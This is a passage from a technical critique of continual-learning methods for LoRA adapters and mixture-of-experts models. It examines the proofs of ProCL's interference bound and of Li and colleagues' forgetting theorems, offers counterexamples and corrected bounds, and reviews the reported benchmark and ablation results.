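$W_{\text{orig}}$ is the value of $W$ when the task began, and $\gamma$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The initial value of $\gamma$ is $1/(1 + \text{RMS}(W))$, where RMS is the root-mean-square of the entries, so it is close to 1 if the weights are small.

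After every batch, a consolidation step moves $W$ most of the way to the matrix the model has just used:

$$W \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,W + \lambda\,W_{\text{exec}}$$

The default is $\lambda = 0.9$. When a task ends, the current $W$ becomes the next task's $W_{\text{orig}}$. After training, ProCL discards the router and the frozen copy and uses $W$ as an ordinary LoRA factor, so it adds no inference overhead compared with plain LoRA.

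### Proposition A.1 and its proof

Let $G^t$ be the gradient of task $t$'s loss with respect to $W_{\text{exec}}$, and let $G^t_h$ be the $r$ rows of it that belong to head $h$. For two tasks $t$ and $t'$, Le and Venkatesh define

$$J = \big|\langle G^t, G^{t'}\rangle_F\big| \qquad\qquad S = \sum_h \big|\langle G^t_h, G^{t'}_h\rangle_F\big|$$

$$\beta_h = \sum_n a^{t}_{h,n}\,a^{t'}_{h,n}$$

$J$ is the size of the gradient interaction. $S$ adds up the sizes of its parts, one per head, so that parts with opposite signs can't cancel. $\beta_h$ is the gate overlap for head $h$, and the superscripts on $a$ show which task the gates come from. Proposition A.1 states that

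$$J \;\le\; \big(\max_h \beta_h\big)\, S$$

It adds that $J$ goes to zero under assumption A1, routing specialisation. This is the assumption that each task concentrates its routing weight on a set of programs, and that these sets become disjoint for tasks with distinct inputs.

The proof runs as follows.

1. *Block decomposition.* Different heads occupy different rows of $W_{\text{exec}}$, so $\langle G^t, G^{t'}\rangle_F = \sum_h \langle G^t_h, G^{t'}_h\rangle_F$.
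2. *Routing.* The chain rule gives the gradient for program $n$ as $\sum_h a_{h,n}G_h$. From this, Le and Venkatesh conclude that ProCL multiplies each head's term by $\beta_h$, which makes the interaction $\sum_h \beta_h \langle G^t_h, G^{t'}_h\rangle_F$.
3. *Cauchy–Schwarz.* $\beta_h$ is the inner product of two vectors with entries $a_{h,n}$, one for each task. The routing weights sum to one and the scales are below one, so each vector has length at most 1, and $\beta_h \le 1$.
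4. *Triangle inequality.* The size of the sum is at most $\sum_h \beta_h |\langle G^t_h, G^{t'}_h\rangle_F|$. Replacing every $\beta_h$ with the largest one gives the bound.
5. *Disjoint routing.* Under A1, a program with substantial weight in one task has almost none in the other, so every product in $\beta_h$ goes to zero.

The routing step is wrong, for two separate reasons.

#### The gates do not multiply the gradient in J

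$J$ is defined using gradients with respect to the blended matrix, $W_{\text{exec}}$. The chain rule introduces the routing weights only in the gradients with respect to the programs. So $\langle G^t, G^{t'}\rangle_F$ should not contain a factor of $\beta_h$, and the block decomposition alone gives only $J \le S$.

The printed inequality can't be right, because it fails with one program unless $J$ is zero. The single head then has a routing weight of 1, so $S = J$ and $\beta_1$ is the product of two scales, which is below 1. The proposition would therefore require $J \le \beta_1 J$, which is false for nonzero $J$. With more programs, the inequality fails whenever the heads' terms are nonzero and all have the same sign, since $J$ then equals $S$.

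Routing can still influence $J$ indirectly, because it changes the model's outputs and therefore its errors. But Proposition A.1 doesn't analyse that effect.

If this were the only gap, defining $J$ with the programs' gradients would easily fix it. That definition would also be more useful, because the programs are what a training step changes.

#### Heads add into the same program

Take the inner product of the two tasks' gradients for each program and add up the results. Since each program's gradient is a sum over heads, this produces a term for every pair of heads:

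$$\sum_n \Big\langle \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial W^{(n)}},\, \frac{\partial L_{t'}}{\partial W^{(n)}}\Big\rangle_F = \sum_{h,h'} \beta_{hh'}\,\langle G^t_h, G^{t'}_{h'}\rangle_F$$

$$\beta_{hh'} = \sum_n a^{t}_{h,n}\,a^{t'}_{h',n}$$

The proof keeps only the terms with $h = h'$, where $\beta_{hh} = \beta_h$, and drops the rest on the grounds that blocks of different heads don't overlap. They don't overlap in $W_{\text{exec}}$, where head 1 has the first four rows and head 2 the next four. But a program has only four rows, and every head that uses it adds its gradient to all four, so the blocks overlap there.

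Two programs are enough for a counterexample. Let the programs be single numbers, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with an input of 1, scales of 1 and no frozen copy. In task 1, head 1 uses program 1 and head 2 uses program 2, so the model outputs $(p_1, p_2)$. In task 2, the heads swap programs, so the model outputs $(p_2, p_1)$. No head uses the same program in both tasks, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both zero.

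Give both tasks the target $(1, -1)$ and a loss of half the squared error, and start from $p_1 = p_2 = 0$:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient for the blended matrix | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | +2 |
| gradient for the programs | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | −2 |
| value implied by the proof | | | 0 |

The tasks are directly opposed, although the blended matrix suggests that they help each other and the proof implies that they don't interact. Training on task 1 sets the programs to $(1, -1)$ and reduces task 1's loss from 1 to 0. Training on task 2 then sets them to $(-1, 1)$, which changes task 1's output to $(-1, 1)$ and raises its loss to 4, four times what it was before any training.

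ProCL allows such a swap because each head has its own keys. Assumption A1 rules it out, since A1 gives each task one set of programs for all heads, and in this example both tasks use both programs. The example therefore refutes the inequality and the idea that small values of $\beta_h$ are enough, but it doesn't show whether interference vanishes under A1.

Theorem E.1 by Pu and colleagues avoids both problems, because it uses the experts' own gradients and each expert appears in only one place in the layer. (Like any raw gate overlap, $\beta_h$ can also be small just because the gates are uniform.)

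### A version that holds

The repair is to keep a coefficient for each pair of heads. Suppose the two tasks use disjoint sets of programs, the same set for all of a task's heads, and no head puts more than a share $\varepsilon$ of its weight outside its task's set. Then every $\beta_{hh'}$ is at most $2\varepsilon$:

- On programs in task $t$'s set, the weights for task $t$ sum to at most 1, and each weight for $t'$ is at most $\varepsilon$. These programs contribute at most $\varepsilon$.
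- On all other programs, the weights for task $t$ sum to at most $\varepsilon$, and each weight for $t'$ is at most 1. These also contribute at most $\varepsilon$.

The triangle inequality and Cauchy–Schwarz then limit the interaction on the programs:

$$\Big|\sum_{h,h'}\beta_{hh'}\langle G^t_h, G^{t'}_{h'}\rangle_F\Big| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon \sum_{h,h'}\big|\langle G^t_h, G^{t'}_{h'}\rangle_F\big| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon N\,\lVert G^t\rVert_F\,\lVert G^{t'}\rVert_F$$

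The factor $N$ is the product of two factors of $\sqrt N$, one for each task, because the lengths of a gradient's $N$ blocks can add up to $\sqrt N$ times the length of the whole gradient. If one task uses programs 1 and 2, the other uses programs 3 and 4, and each head puts 5% of its weight outside its task's set, then no coefficient exceeds 0.1. If the heads also spread their weight evenly within and outside the sets, each coefficient is at most 0.0475.

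Le and Venkatesh's conclusion therefore holds in the limit for the programs' gradients, provided those gradients stay bounded. The terms of $S$ may change as the routing sharpens, so their argument that $S$ causes no trouble because it is a finite sum of finite terms is incomplete. If $\beta_h$ fell as $1/k$ while $S$ grew in proportion to $k$, their product would never shrink. The gap is fairly mild, since bounded errors and inputs keep a linear layer's gradient bounded, and gradient clipping would bound it directly.

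The number of programs is a more serious limit. With the default of four, at most four tasks can use disjoint sets of programs. Le and Venkatesh also test ProCL on a sequence of 15 tasks. With four programs, at least one would have to serve four or more of those tasks, however well the router works. They acknowledge that a fixed number of programs may force unrelated tasks to share programs.

#### Parameters outside the bound

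Every task uses the encoder, keys, scales and $\gamma$, which train along with the programs. The repaired bound has no terms for them or for the changes they could make to an old task's blend.

Proposition A.1 also treats $W$ as the layer's whole weight matrix, with output $xW_{\text{exec}}^{\top}$, although $W$ is only one of two factors. Le and Venkatesh state that this simplification "does not affect the nature of the theoretical analysis". That would be true of a single matrix, but if ProCL routes only one of the two factors, all tasks share the other.

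Suppose one factor has two programs, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the other is a shared number, $b$. Task 1 outputs $a_1b$ and task 2 outputs $a_2b$. All three numbers start at 1, and task 1 has a target of 1, so its loss starts at zero. If task 2 has a target of 4, gradient descent on task 2 raises $a_2$ and $b$ equally until both are 2. Task 1's output is then 2, although $a_1$ hasn't changed. If the second factor also had a separate program for each task, training on task 2 couldn't change task 1's output in this way.

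The same problem arises in real adapters. Wang, Su and Ma (2026), in *Bilinear Optimization Divergence*, write the factors as $A_0$ and $B_0$ when a new task begins and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ for their later changes. Apart from a constant scale, the adapter then changes by

$$B_0\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A_0 + \Delta B\,\Delta A$$

Making $\Delta A$ harmless for old inputs leaves the middle term unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B by projecting $A$'s gradient away from directions that old inputs used, while continuing to train $B$. The part of the adapter's change that acted on those directions was 19.12% of the size of the whole change. When they froze $B$ after the first task and also projected each actual step of $A$ after the optimiser had computed it, the share fell to 0.005%. Over four tasks, the stricter method improved BWT from −2.47 to −0.86, with almost no change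 in average accuracy.

Wang and colleagues changed two things at once, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from freezing $B$. Algebraically, though, a guarantee for one LoRA factor gives a guarantee for the adapter only if the other factor meets some further condition.

### What consolidation does to separate programs

The original and repaired bounds apply only to gradient steps. ProCL also changes $W$ by consolidation, which writes head $h$'s blend into program $h$, regardless of which programs went into the blend. A program can therefore change a great deal without receiving any gradient.

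Suppose an old task has left two single-number programs at $(1, -1)$, and on a new task both heads select program 1. Let $\gamma = 1$, as in Le and Venkatesh's proof, and let both scales be 0.5, the value at $s_n = 0$. Program 2 has a routing weight of zero, so its gradient is zero. Ignoring the gradient steps on program 1, consolidation alone produces this:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
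| start of new task | 1 | −1 |
| after 1 batch | 1.45 | −0.55 |
| after 2 batches | 1.70 | −0.30 |
| after 3 batches | 1.83 | −0.17 |
| limit | 2 | 0 |

In the first batch, for example, program 2 becomes $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times (-1 + 0.5 \times 1) = -0.55$. The frozen copy still holds the old −1, but the copy of program 1 added to it cancels more of that value with each batch. When the task ends, ProCL replaces the frozen copy with the new $W$, which removes the old value there too.

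These changes may well be larger than those from gradient steps, since a single consolidation can replace most of a program. Each question-answering task has 5,000 training examples, so one pass in batches of 16 takes 313 steps. At the stated learning rate of $10^{-5}$, an optimiser like Adam would move an entry of $W$ by about 0.003 over a whole task, even if every step went in the same direction.

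The order of operations in the published algorithm weakens the gradient steps further. ProCL computes $W_{\text{exec}}$ before the gradient step, then uses the same matrix for consolidation afterwards. If the code follows this order exactly, consolidation preserves only a tenth of each gradient step on the programs when $\lambda = 0.9$. When $\lambda = 1$ it preserves none, so the programs could change only through new blends of old material. This doesn't apply if the code recomputes $W_{\text{exec}}$ after the step, which it may do.

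Le and Venkatesh do have a result about consolidation, Proposition A.2. It holds that within one task, the expected value of $W$ approaches

$$W^* = \gamma W_{\text{orig}} + \mathbb{E}[\hat W(x)]$$

where the average is over the task's inputs, and that the distance shrinks by a factor of $1-\lambda$ per update. The proof treats the blend $\hat W(x)$ as fixed, on the assumption that consolidation changes the programs only slowly. But with $\lambda = 0.9$, one update covers 90% of the distance to the target. The target also moves, because ProCL builds the blend from $W$ itself. In the example, program 1's first target is 1.5, but it ends up at 2, and the distance to that limit shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per batch instead of 0.1.

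#### Without the router, every task uses every program

Removing the router after training is an even bigger problem for the argument. Zero gate overlap protects an old task only while its gates are in place, and the finished ProCL model has no gates. Every input runs through all of $W$, as if every block's gate were 1.

For the model people actually use, the first-order effect of a gradient step on new task $B$ on old task $A$ is therefore

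$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta \sum_{n,h} a^{B}_{h,n}\,\langle G^A_n, G^B_h\rangle_F$$

where $G^A$ is $A$'s gradient when the model runs on $W$ directly. Only $B$'s gates appear. Their routing weights sum to one for every head, so they can move the change from one block to another but can't make it vanish. Suppose that in training, task $A$ used only program 1 and task $B$ used only program 2. Every $\beta_{hh'}$ is zero, but $B$'s training still changes the second block of the matrix that $A$'s inputs now pass through.

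If ProCL retains old tasks well, the bound is unlikely to be the reason. The frozen copy is a more plausible explanation, because it adds most of the old adapter back in at every batch.

### Benchmark results

Le and Venkatesh trained six language models on three question-answering datasets in sequence: BoolQ (yes/no questions), SQuAD (answers taken from a passage) and AdversarialQA (similar questions written to mislead models). The strongest baseline on average was DEAL, introduced in *Data Efficient Adaptation in Large Language Models via Continuous Low-Rank Fine-Tuning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025). DEAL has no router and treats each LoRA factor as a core of old knowledge plus noise. One small network filters out the noise with wavelet-like kernels, and another adds what the new task requires, while penalties discourage changes to the core.

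The scores are means of three runs:

| Model | Sequential LoRA | O-LoRA | DEAL | ProCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.7 | 68.1 | 66.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.5 | 56.6 | 68.2 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.1 | 58.6 | 72.9 | 72.8 |
| Flan-T5-Base | 61.3 | 54.2 | 61.4 | 62.8 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 62.0 | 61.6 | 55.9 | 63.4 |
| average | 61.2 | 61.9 | 66.2 | 69.1 |

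ProCL beat sequential LoRA on all six models, by 7.9 points on average. The two Qwen models account for 71% of that gain. Its 2.9-point lead over DEAL depends heavily on Flan-T5-Large, where DEAL's runs varied a lot (a standard deviation of 8.7). Without that model, the lead falls to 2.0 points.

The replay baseline averaged 61.2, the same as sequential LoRA. This is odd because replaying a small share of old examples removed nearly all the forgetting in Ma and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B. The tasks differ, but Le and Venkatesh's replay baseline may have been weak.

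The scores also measure more than retention. Le and Venkatesh average accuracy over the tasks in each round, then over the three rounds. If each round covers the tasks trained so far, BoolQ accuracy makes up 61% of the final score. A third of the score is BoolQ accuracy immediately after training on BoolQ, before training on other tasks could cause forgetting.

They do report forgetting on BoolQ separately, as the average drop in accuracy after the later tasks. ProCL lost 4.63 points on Flan-T5-Base and under 10 on both Qwen models, where sequential LoRA and O-LoRA often lost more than 20. On Flan-T5-Large, DEAL lost 45.97 points. So ProCL seems to forget less, at least on BoolQ.

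On a sequence of 15 text-classification tasks, ProCL's average accuracy was 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than sequential LoRA's and 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than DEAL's, across four models. These gains are fairly consistent, and they occurred with only four programs, too few for each task to have its own.

### What the ablations support

Le and Venkatesh removed or replaced one component of ProCL at a time, on three of the models:

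| Question-answering score | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Flan-T5-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| full ProCL | 69.8 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.2 | 62.8 ± 1.0 |
| uniform routing weights | 69.0 ± 1.6 | 70.1 ± 1.3 | 60.4 ± 0.9 |
| random routing weights | 67.5 ± 1.4 | 68.6 ± 1.2 | 61.8 ± 1.2 |
| no consolidation | 68.2 ± 1.0 | 69.4 ± 0.8 | 60.1 ± 1.3 |
| no frozen copy | 65.9 ± 0.3 | 67.1 ± 0.4 | 61.6 ± 0.8 |
| sequential LoRA | 67.7 ± 0.9 | 52.5 ± 1.9 | 61.3 ± 2.2 |

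ProCL's largest gain over sequential LoRA is 20 points, on Qwen3-4B. Uniform routing, which cannot separate tasks, achieves 17.6 of those points, so most of the gain did not come from different tasks using different programs.

Learned routing did better than uniform routing on all three models, by 0.8, 2.4 and 2.4 points. The difference on Llama-3.2-3B is well within the variation between runs. The other two differences are each about three times their standard error, which is reasonable evidence of a real benefit, although each setting had only three runs.

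That benefit may come from letting the heads differ rather than from separating tasks. Uniform weights make all four heads produce the same blend, so $\hat W$ contains four copies of one four-row block instead of 16 different rows. Learned routing removes this restriction, which could help even if every task used the same weights. A better control would let each head learn its own weights but keep them the same for all tasks. If full ProCL still did better than this control, input-dependent routing would be a reasonable explanation for the extra gain.

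The results for different numbers of programs are also weak evidence for separation. On Llama-3.2-3B, one program scored 62.87 ± 3.18, four scored 69.78 ± 0.60 and sixteen scored 66.29 ± 1.70. The low score with one program is hard to attribute to the lack of routing, because four programs with uniform weights don't separate tasks either, and they scored 69.0. ProCL with one program also scored nearly five points below sequential LoRA (67.7), which has no programs and is the method ProCL is meant to improve on.

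One possible explanation is that consolidation inflates the adapter. With a single program, $\gamma$ near 1 and a scale of 0.5, consolidation roughly doubles the whole factor during each task, as it did to program 1 in the earlier example. With four programs and uniform weights, it only adds the average of the four blocks to each block, a much smaller change if the blocks differ. This explanation does not require any separation between tasks, but it is a guess, because Le and Venkatesh may not have used these settings.

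Removing the frozen copy caused the largest drop on both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. There is independent evidence that mixing in an old checkpoint can reduce forgetting without a router. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) trained one LoRA adapter on four classification tasks in sequence, averaging it four times per task with a frozen checkpoint from the start of that task. On Qwen3-14B, final accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 78.6% when they replayed old examples instead. Averaging worked less well on small models, and at 1.7 billion parameters its accuracy was 2.7 points below that of a method that combines replay with adaptive merging.

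However, the drop in ProCL probably overstates how much the frozen copy adds to ordinary training. Without that copy, consolidation keeps mixing $W$ with scaled-down blends of itself. If every scale is 0.9, the largest block shrinks by at least 9% per batch unless gradient steps make up for it, and hardly any of the old adapter would be left after 313 batches. The ablation therefore compares ProCL with a method that erases the old adapter, which is worse than just failing to anchor it.

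The ablations are decent evidence that ProCL's components work well together, and weaker evidence that learned routing adds a couple of points on some models. They can't confirm the mechanism in Proposition A.1, because Le and Venkatesh report neither $\beta_h$ nor $J$. Measuring the overlaps would take little computation, since with four programs each routed factor has only 16 routing weights per batch, and the averages for each task would be enough to compute every $\beta_{hh'}$.

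Chowdhury, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) report comparable measurements for a different design in *Routing Is Not Enough*. They attached LoRA adapters to the experts of Phi-tiny-MoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, and trained it on a mixture of Python code and biomedical text. Only 5.6% of the experts used by either kind of text were used by both, and the cosine between the adapter gradients from the two kinds of text was −0.002. Yet perplexity on code (the exponential of the average log-loss, so lower is better) was 392 after training on code alone, 613 when a fifth of the examples were biomedical, and 1,075 when half were.

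Some of that damage comes from training on less code. Chowdhury and colleagues checked this on another model, OLMoE, with maths as the second subject. Perplexity on code was 28.5 after training on code alone and 40.5 after training on a half-and-half mixture of code and maths. Training on the same reduced amount of code without any maths gave 35.4, so the maths examples seem to have caused the remaining rise of about 5.

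They attribute the remaining harm to nearly orthogonal gradients that compete within the same adapter. But orthogonal gradients don't interfere to first order, so the cosine can't explain the harm. Near-disjoint routing would also produce a near-zero cosine, because gradients on different experts have no parameters in common. The training was joint and the perplexities were very high throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much ProCL would forget. It does suggest that Le and Venkatesh would have needed to measure forgetting directly even if they had measured both quantities and found them close to zero.

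## A linear model in which routing provably specialises

The bound for ProCL and Theorem E.3 of Pu and colleagues both assume that the router sends different tasks to different places. In *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) try to prove this for linear experts trained on a fixed pool of recurring regression tasks. They argue that each expert settles on one task or one group of similar tasks, as long as the router stops training in time. Some of the published proofs contain errors, but the conclusion about forgetting mostly holds if the router does specialise.

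### Tasks, experts and updates

The pool contains $N$ tasks. Task $n$ has a target vector $w_n$ with $d$ entries, and the correct output for an input $x$ is $x \cdot w_n$. Each round draws one task at random and supplies $s$ fresh examples of it. Since $s$ is smaller than $d$, many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly. One example's input is a multiple of the task's feature signal, $v_n$, a vector unique to that task, which the router uses to identify it. The other inputs are random noise.

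There are $M$ experts, and each is a single weight vector that starts at zero. The router has a vector $\theta_m$ for each expert, and the expert's score is the sum of $\theta_m \cdot x$ over the round's examples. The router adds a random number between 0 and $\lambda$ to every score and gives the whole round to the expert with the highest total. That expert moves to the nearest weights that fit all $s$ examples:

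$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + P\,(w_n - w_{\text{old}})$$

$P$ is the projection onto the span of the round's inputs. Plain gradient descent run to convergence makes the same minimum change, as in the earlier two-parameter example. The other experts don't change.

An expert's error on a task is the squared distance between its weights and the task's target. For standard Gaussian inputs, this equals the mean squared error on new examples.

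### Two rounds by hand

Let $r = 1 - s/d$, the share of directions that a round leaves untouched. If the inputs point in random directions, one round on task B changes an expert's expected error on task A to

$$r\,\lVert w_{\text{old}} - w_A\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert w_B - w_A\rVert^2$$

The first term comes from directions that the round's examples don't cover, where the expert keeps its old weights. The second comes from directions they do cover, where the expert now matches B. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add.

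Take $r = 0.5$ (10 examples and 20 parameters, say) and targets of length 1. An untrained expert has an error of 1 on task A, and one round on A halves it to 0.5. What happens next depends on the second round:

| Second round | Expected error on A | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| opposite task, same expert | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.25 | +1.75 |
| task with a perpendicular target, same expert | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 | +0.75 |
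| any task, different expert | 0.5 | 0 |
| task A again, same expert | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −0.25 |

After training on the opposite task, the expert is worse at A than it was before any training. A separate expert prevents this, but it also loses the improvement that repeating A would have brought. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact expected forgetting for a single linear learner, and its two-task formula also gives 1.75 for opposite tasks.

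(The calculation ignores the signal, which always covers one particular direction. The proofs in Li and colleagues' paper make the same simplification.)

### An error in the single-expert formula

Proposition 4 of Li and colleagues gives the forgetting of a single expert, the baseline for their comparison. Let $W$ be the average squared length of the targets in the pool, and let $D$ be the average squared distance between two random draws, including draws of the same task. The proposition says that average forgetting after round $t$ is

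$$\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1}(r^{\tau}-r^{t})(D-W)$$

Suppose the pool consists of two opposite tasks with targets of length 1. Then $W = 1$ and $D = 2$, since the squared distance between two draws is equally likely to be 0 or 4. With $r = 0.5$ and $t = 2$, the formula gives 0.25, but the correct average is 0.75. The second round is equally likely to repeat the first task or bring the opposite one, and forgetting is −0.25 in the first case and 1.75 in the second.

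The proof goes wrong when it averages over pairs of rounds. It uses $D$ for the expected squared distance between the tasks of any two rounds, even when it compares a round with itself and the distance is zero. The correction adds a term:

$$\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\Big[(r^{\tau}-r^{t})(D-W) + (1-r)(1-r^{t-\tau})\,D\Big]$$

This gives 0.75 in the example. The difference matters more over a long sequence. As $t$ grows, the published formula goes to zero, which would mean that a single expert's average forgetting vanishes. The corrected formula approaches $(1-r)D$, or 1 in the example. A single expert therefore keeps forgetting as long as tasks keep switching, and Proposition 4 leaves out most of the advantage that separate experts could have.

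### How the router learns

In most MoE models, the gate multiplies the expert's output, so the task's own loss trains the router. In this model, the regression loss has no gradient for the router, because the chosen expert has already fitted the round's data perfectly and its output isn't multiplied by the gate. Li and colleagues train the router with two other losses instead.

Their new one is the locality loss, which penalises changes to the experts:

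$$L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_m \pi_m\,\lVert w^{(m)}_{\text{new}} - w^{(m)}_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

Here $\pi_m$ is the softmax of the router's scores. Only the chosen expert has changed, so the sum has one nonzero term. In the two-round example, the root-mean-square movement in the second round is 0.5 if task A returns to the expert that has already learned it, 0.71 if a task goes to an untrained expert, and 1.12 if the opposite task goes to A's expert. The loss is therefore lower when a repeated task returns to its expert and a conflicting task goes to an untrained one.

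The other loss balances the load by penalising experts that the router already uses heavily. It is $\alpha M \sum_m f_m P_m$, where $f_m$ is the fraction of rounds that expert $m$ has received so far and $P_m$ is the average over rounds of its softmax weight, counting only the rounds it received.

Both losses push the router in the same direction. For the chosen expert $c$, the gradient at round $t$ is

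$$\nabla_{\theta_c}L = \pi_c(1-\pi_c)\Big(\lVert w^{(c)}_{\text{new}} - w^{(c)}_{\text{old}}\rVert + \frac{\alpha M f_c}{t}\Big)\sum_i x_i$$

A gradient step thus lowers the chosen expert's score on the inputs it has just received and raises the scores of all the others. A good choice lowers the chosen expert's score less than a bad one, but no choice raises it. This is why continued training eventually reverses what the router has learned.

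### Why router training has to stop

Li and colleagues divide training into stages. The first lasts $T_1 = \lceil M/\eta\rceil$ rounds, where $\eta$ is the router's learning rate. During this stage, load balancing dominates and tasks spread over the experts. By the end, each expert has a preferred task, the one whose signal its router vector responds to most strongly. Experts with the same preferred task form a set.

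Proposition 2 describes what happens to the scores if router training continues. Let $\sigma_0$ be the typical size of differences between the entries of two tasks' targets. Leaving out constants:

| Round | Score gap within a set | Score gap between sets |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta^{-1}\sigma_0^{-0.25}M$ | at most $\sigma_0^{1.75}$ | about $\sigma_0^{0.75}$ |
| $\eta^{-1}\sigma_0^{-0.75}M$ | at most $\sigma_0^{1.75}$ | at most $\sigma_0^{1.75}$ |

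The gap between sets first opens because an expert that isn't chosen gains score in proportion to its softmax weight. Experts in the right set start with slightly more weight, so they gain faster than those outside it. Later, the router alternates among the experts in the set. Each loses score when it is chosen and regains some when it isn't, so their scores stay roughly level. Meanwhile, the experts outside the set don't receive this task, so their scores on it only rise, until one eventually overtakes the set, receives the task and overwrites what it had learned.

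The remedy is to stop training the router before the gap closes. After $T_1$, the algorithm flags every expert whose score has come within a threshold $\Gamma$ of a chosen expert's, and it freezes the router once it has flagged them all. Both $\Gamma$ and the routing noise $\lambda$ are of order $\sigma_0^{1.25}$, which lies between the two gap sizes. The noise can therefore move a task among the experts in its set, but not to another set. By Proposition 3, each expert in the set is equally likely to receive the task.

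These results concern very small $\sigma_0$. In the simulations $\sigma_0$ is 0.4, so the three powers of $\sigma_0$ are 0.50 for the gap between sets, 0.32 for the noise and 0.20 for the gap within a set. These values are close enough that the constants the theory leaves out could easily matter.

### What the forgetting theorems say

Theorem 1 covers the case with more experts than tasks. During exploration, its bound on average forgetting is

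$$\mathbb{E}[F_t] < \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\big(r^{L_\tau}-r^{L_t}\big)(D-W)$$

$L_\tau$ and $L_t$ are the numbers of rounds that round $\tau$'s expert has trained on by rounds $\tau$ and $t$. This is Proposition 4 with each expert's own count of rounds in place of the overall count. After exploration, the theorem states that

$$(t-1)\,\mathbb{E}[F_t] = (T_1-1)\,\mathbb{E}[F_{T_1}]$$

So total forgetting stops growing after about $M/\eta$ rounds, and from then on the average falls only because it covers more rounds. For example, if average forgetting is 0.4 at round 20, it will be 0.04 at round 191, even though the total is still 7.6 and no old task has recovered.

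The bound for the exploration stage has the same error as Proposition 4. When two rounds of the opposite-task example share an expert, the bound limits forgetting to 0.25, but the true average is 0.75 if repeats and opposites are equally likely. The equation for later rounds is not exact either. It relies on the claim in Proposition 1 that the experts stop changing after $T_1$, whose proof uses a lemma that a repeated task leaves its expert unchanged. The lemma is false with fresh examples, since a repeat moved the expert in the two-round example and halved its error.

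This second error does little harm once the router has specialised. An expert that receives only its own task moves closer to that task's target, so rounds after $T_1$ add no forgetting. Each earlier round adds a bounded amount, so average forgetting still falls roughly as $T_1/t$. With two opposite tasks and $T_1 = 20$, expected error never exceeds 4, and average forgetting at round 2,000 is at most about 0.04. With a single expert, average forgetting would be close to 1.

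Whether the router specialises is a harder question. The proof that it does also uses the faulty lemma, to show that the locality loss vanishes whenever a task reaches the right expert. The loss instead shrinks only as the expert improves. The router may well still specialise, perhaps with a longer exploration stage, but the published proof doesn't establish this for fresh examples.

#### Fewer experts than tasks

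Theorem 2 covers pools with more tasks than experts, where the tasks fall into $K$ clusters with similar targets. Each expert then specialises in a cluster. For rounds after $T_1$, the bound gains the term

$$\frac{\Psi_1}{t-1}\sum_{\tau=T_1+1}^{t}\big(1-r^{L_t-L_\tau}\big)\,r^{L_t-L_{T_1}-1}$$

where $\Psi_1$ is the average squared distance between two tasks in the same cluster. The last factor shrinks to zero as the expert trains, so this term would vanish. But an expert that keeps switching between similar tasks is in the same position as the single expert above, and the corrected formula says that its forgetting levels off at $(1-r)\Psi_1$. If a cluster has two tasks at a squared distance of 0.1, then $\Psi_1 = 0.05$ and forgetting levels off at 0.025 when $r = 0.5$. This agrees with Li and colleagues' own description of the result, that forgetting converges to a small constant.

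#### How many experts are enough

Both theorems require more experts than there are tasks or clusters to separate, by a logarithmic factor ($M$ of order $N\ln N$ or $K\ln K$). This is because each expert in the proof ends up with a random task, so a small group can easily leave some task without an expert.

If experts choose clusters independently, the chance that each of three clusters gets at least one expert is 62% with five experts, 95% with ten and 99.9% with twenty. Li and colleagues conclude that adding experts "does not enhance learning performance", which is right once every cluster very probably has one. After that, more experts only lengthen exploration, which increases forgetting. Going from 10 to 20 experts with $\eta = 0.5$, for example, raises $T_1$ from 20 rounds to 40.

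#### Which expert the metric tests

The forgetting metric here compares an expert's error on a task just after a round with the same expert's error later, regardless of which expert the router would now choose. If the router sends an old task to the wrong expert but the original expert hasn't changed, measured forgetting is zero. If exploration put task A on an expert that later specialised in B, the metric counts that expert's increased error on A as forgetting, even if the router now sends A to an expert with low error on it. Router drift therefore affects this metric only when it causes an expert to train on the wrong task.

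### Simulations and image experiments

The main simulation has six tasks in three clusters, 2,000 rounds, and 1, 5, 10 or 20 experts. The weight vectors have 10 entries and each round has six examples, so $r = 0.4$. When router training stopped early, forgetting and error in the models with several experts rose during exploration and then fell almost to zero. This took longer with 20 experts than with 10. When router training continued, both measures kept oscillating widely.

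This is what the theory predicts, but the simulation is easier than the theory's general case. Li and colleagues made each task's signal a scaled copy of its target. The signal is one of the training inputs, so the target lies among the directions the examples cover, and an untrained expert learns the task exactly in one round. In the two-round example, the error after the first round would be 0 instead of 0.5, and a repeat really would leave the expert unchanged. So the simulation doesn't test the cases where the lemma fails.

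Another simulation tested four values of the stopping threshold $\Gamma$, with 30 tasks, five experts and 100 repetitions. Forgetting was about the same at all four, but error was lower at the two smallest, where the noise spread each cluster's tasks over several experts.

Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on four classes from the photo collection CIFAR-10: airplane, deer, dog and truck. Each of 300 rounds drew one class and 512 of its images. They tested 1, 4 and 12 experts, and report that several experts again did better than one and that stopping router training again helped. The theory requires more than four experts for four classes. If each expert were assigned a class at random, four experts would cover all four classes 9% of the time, and twelve would do so 87% of the time.

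For two harder collections, with six classes from each, they give average accuracies:

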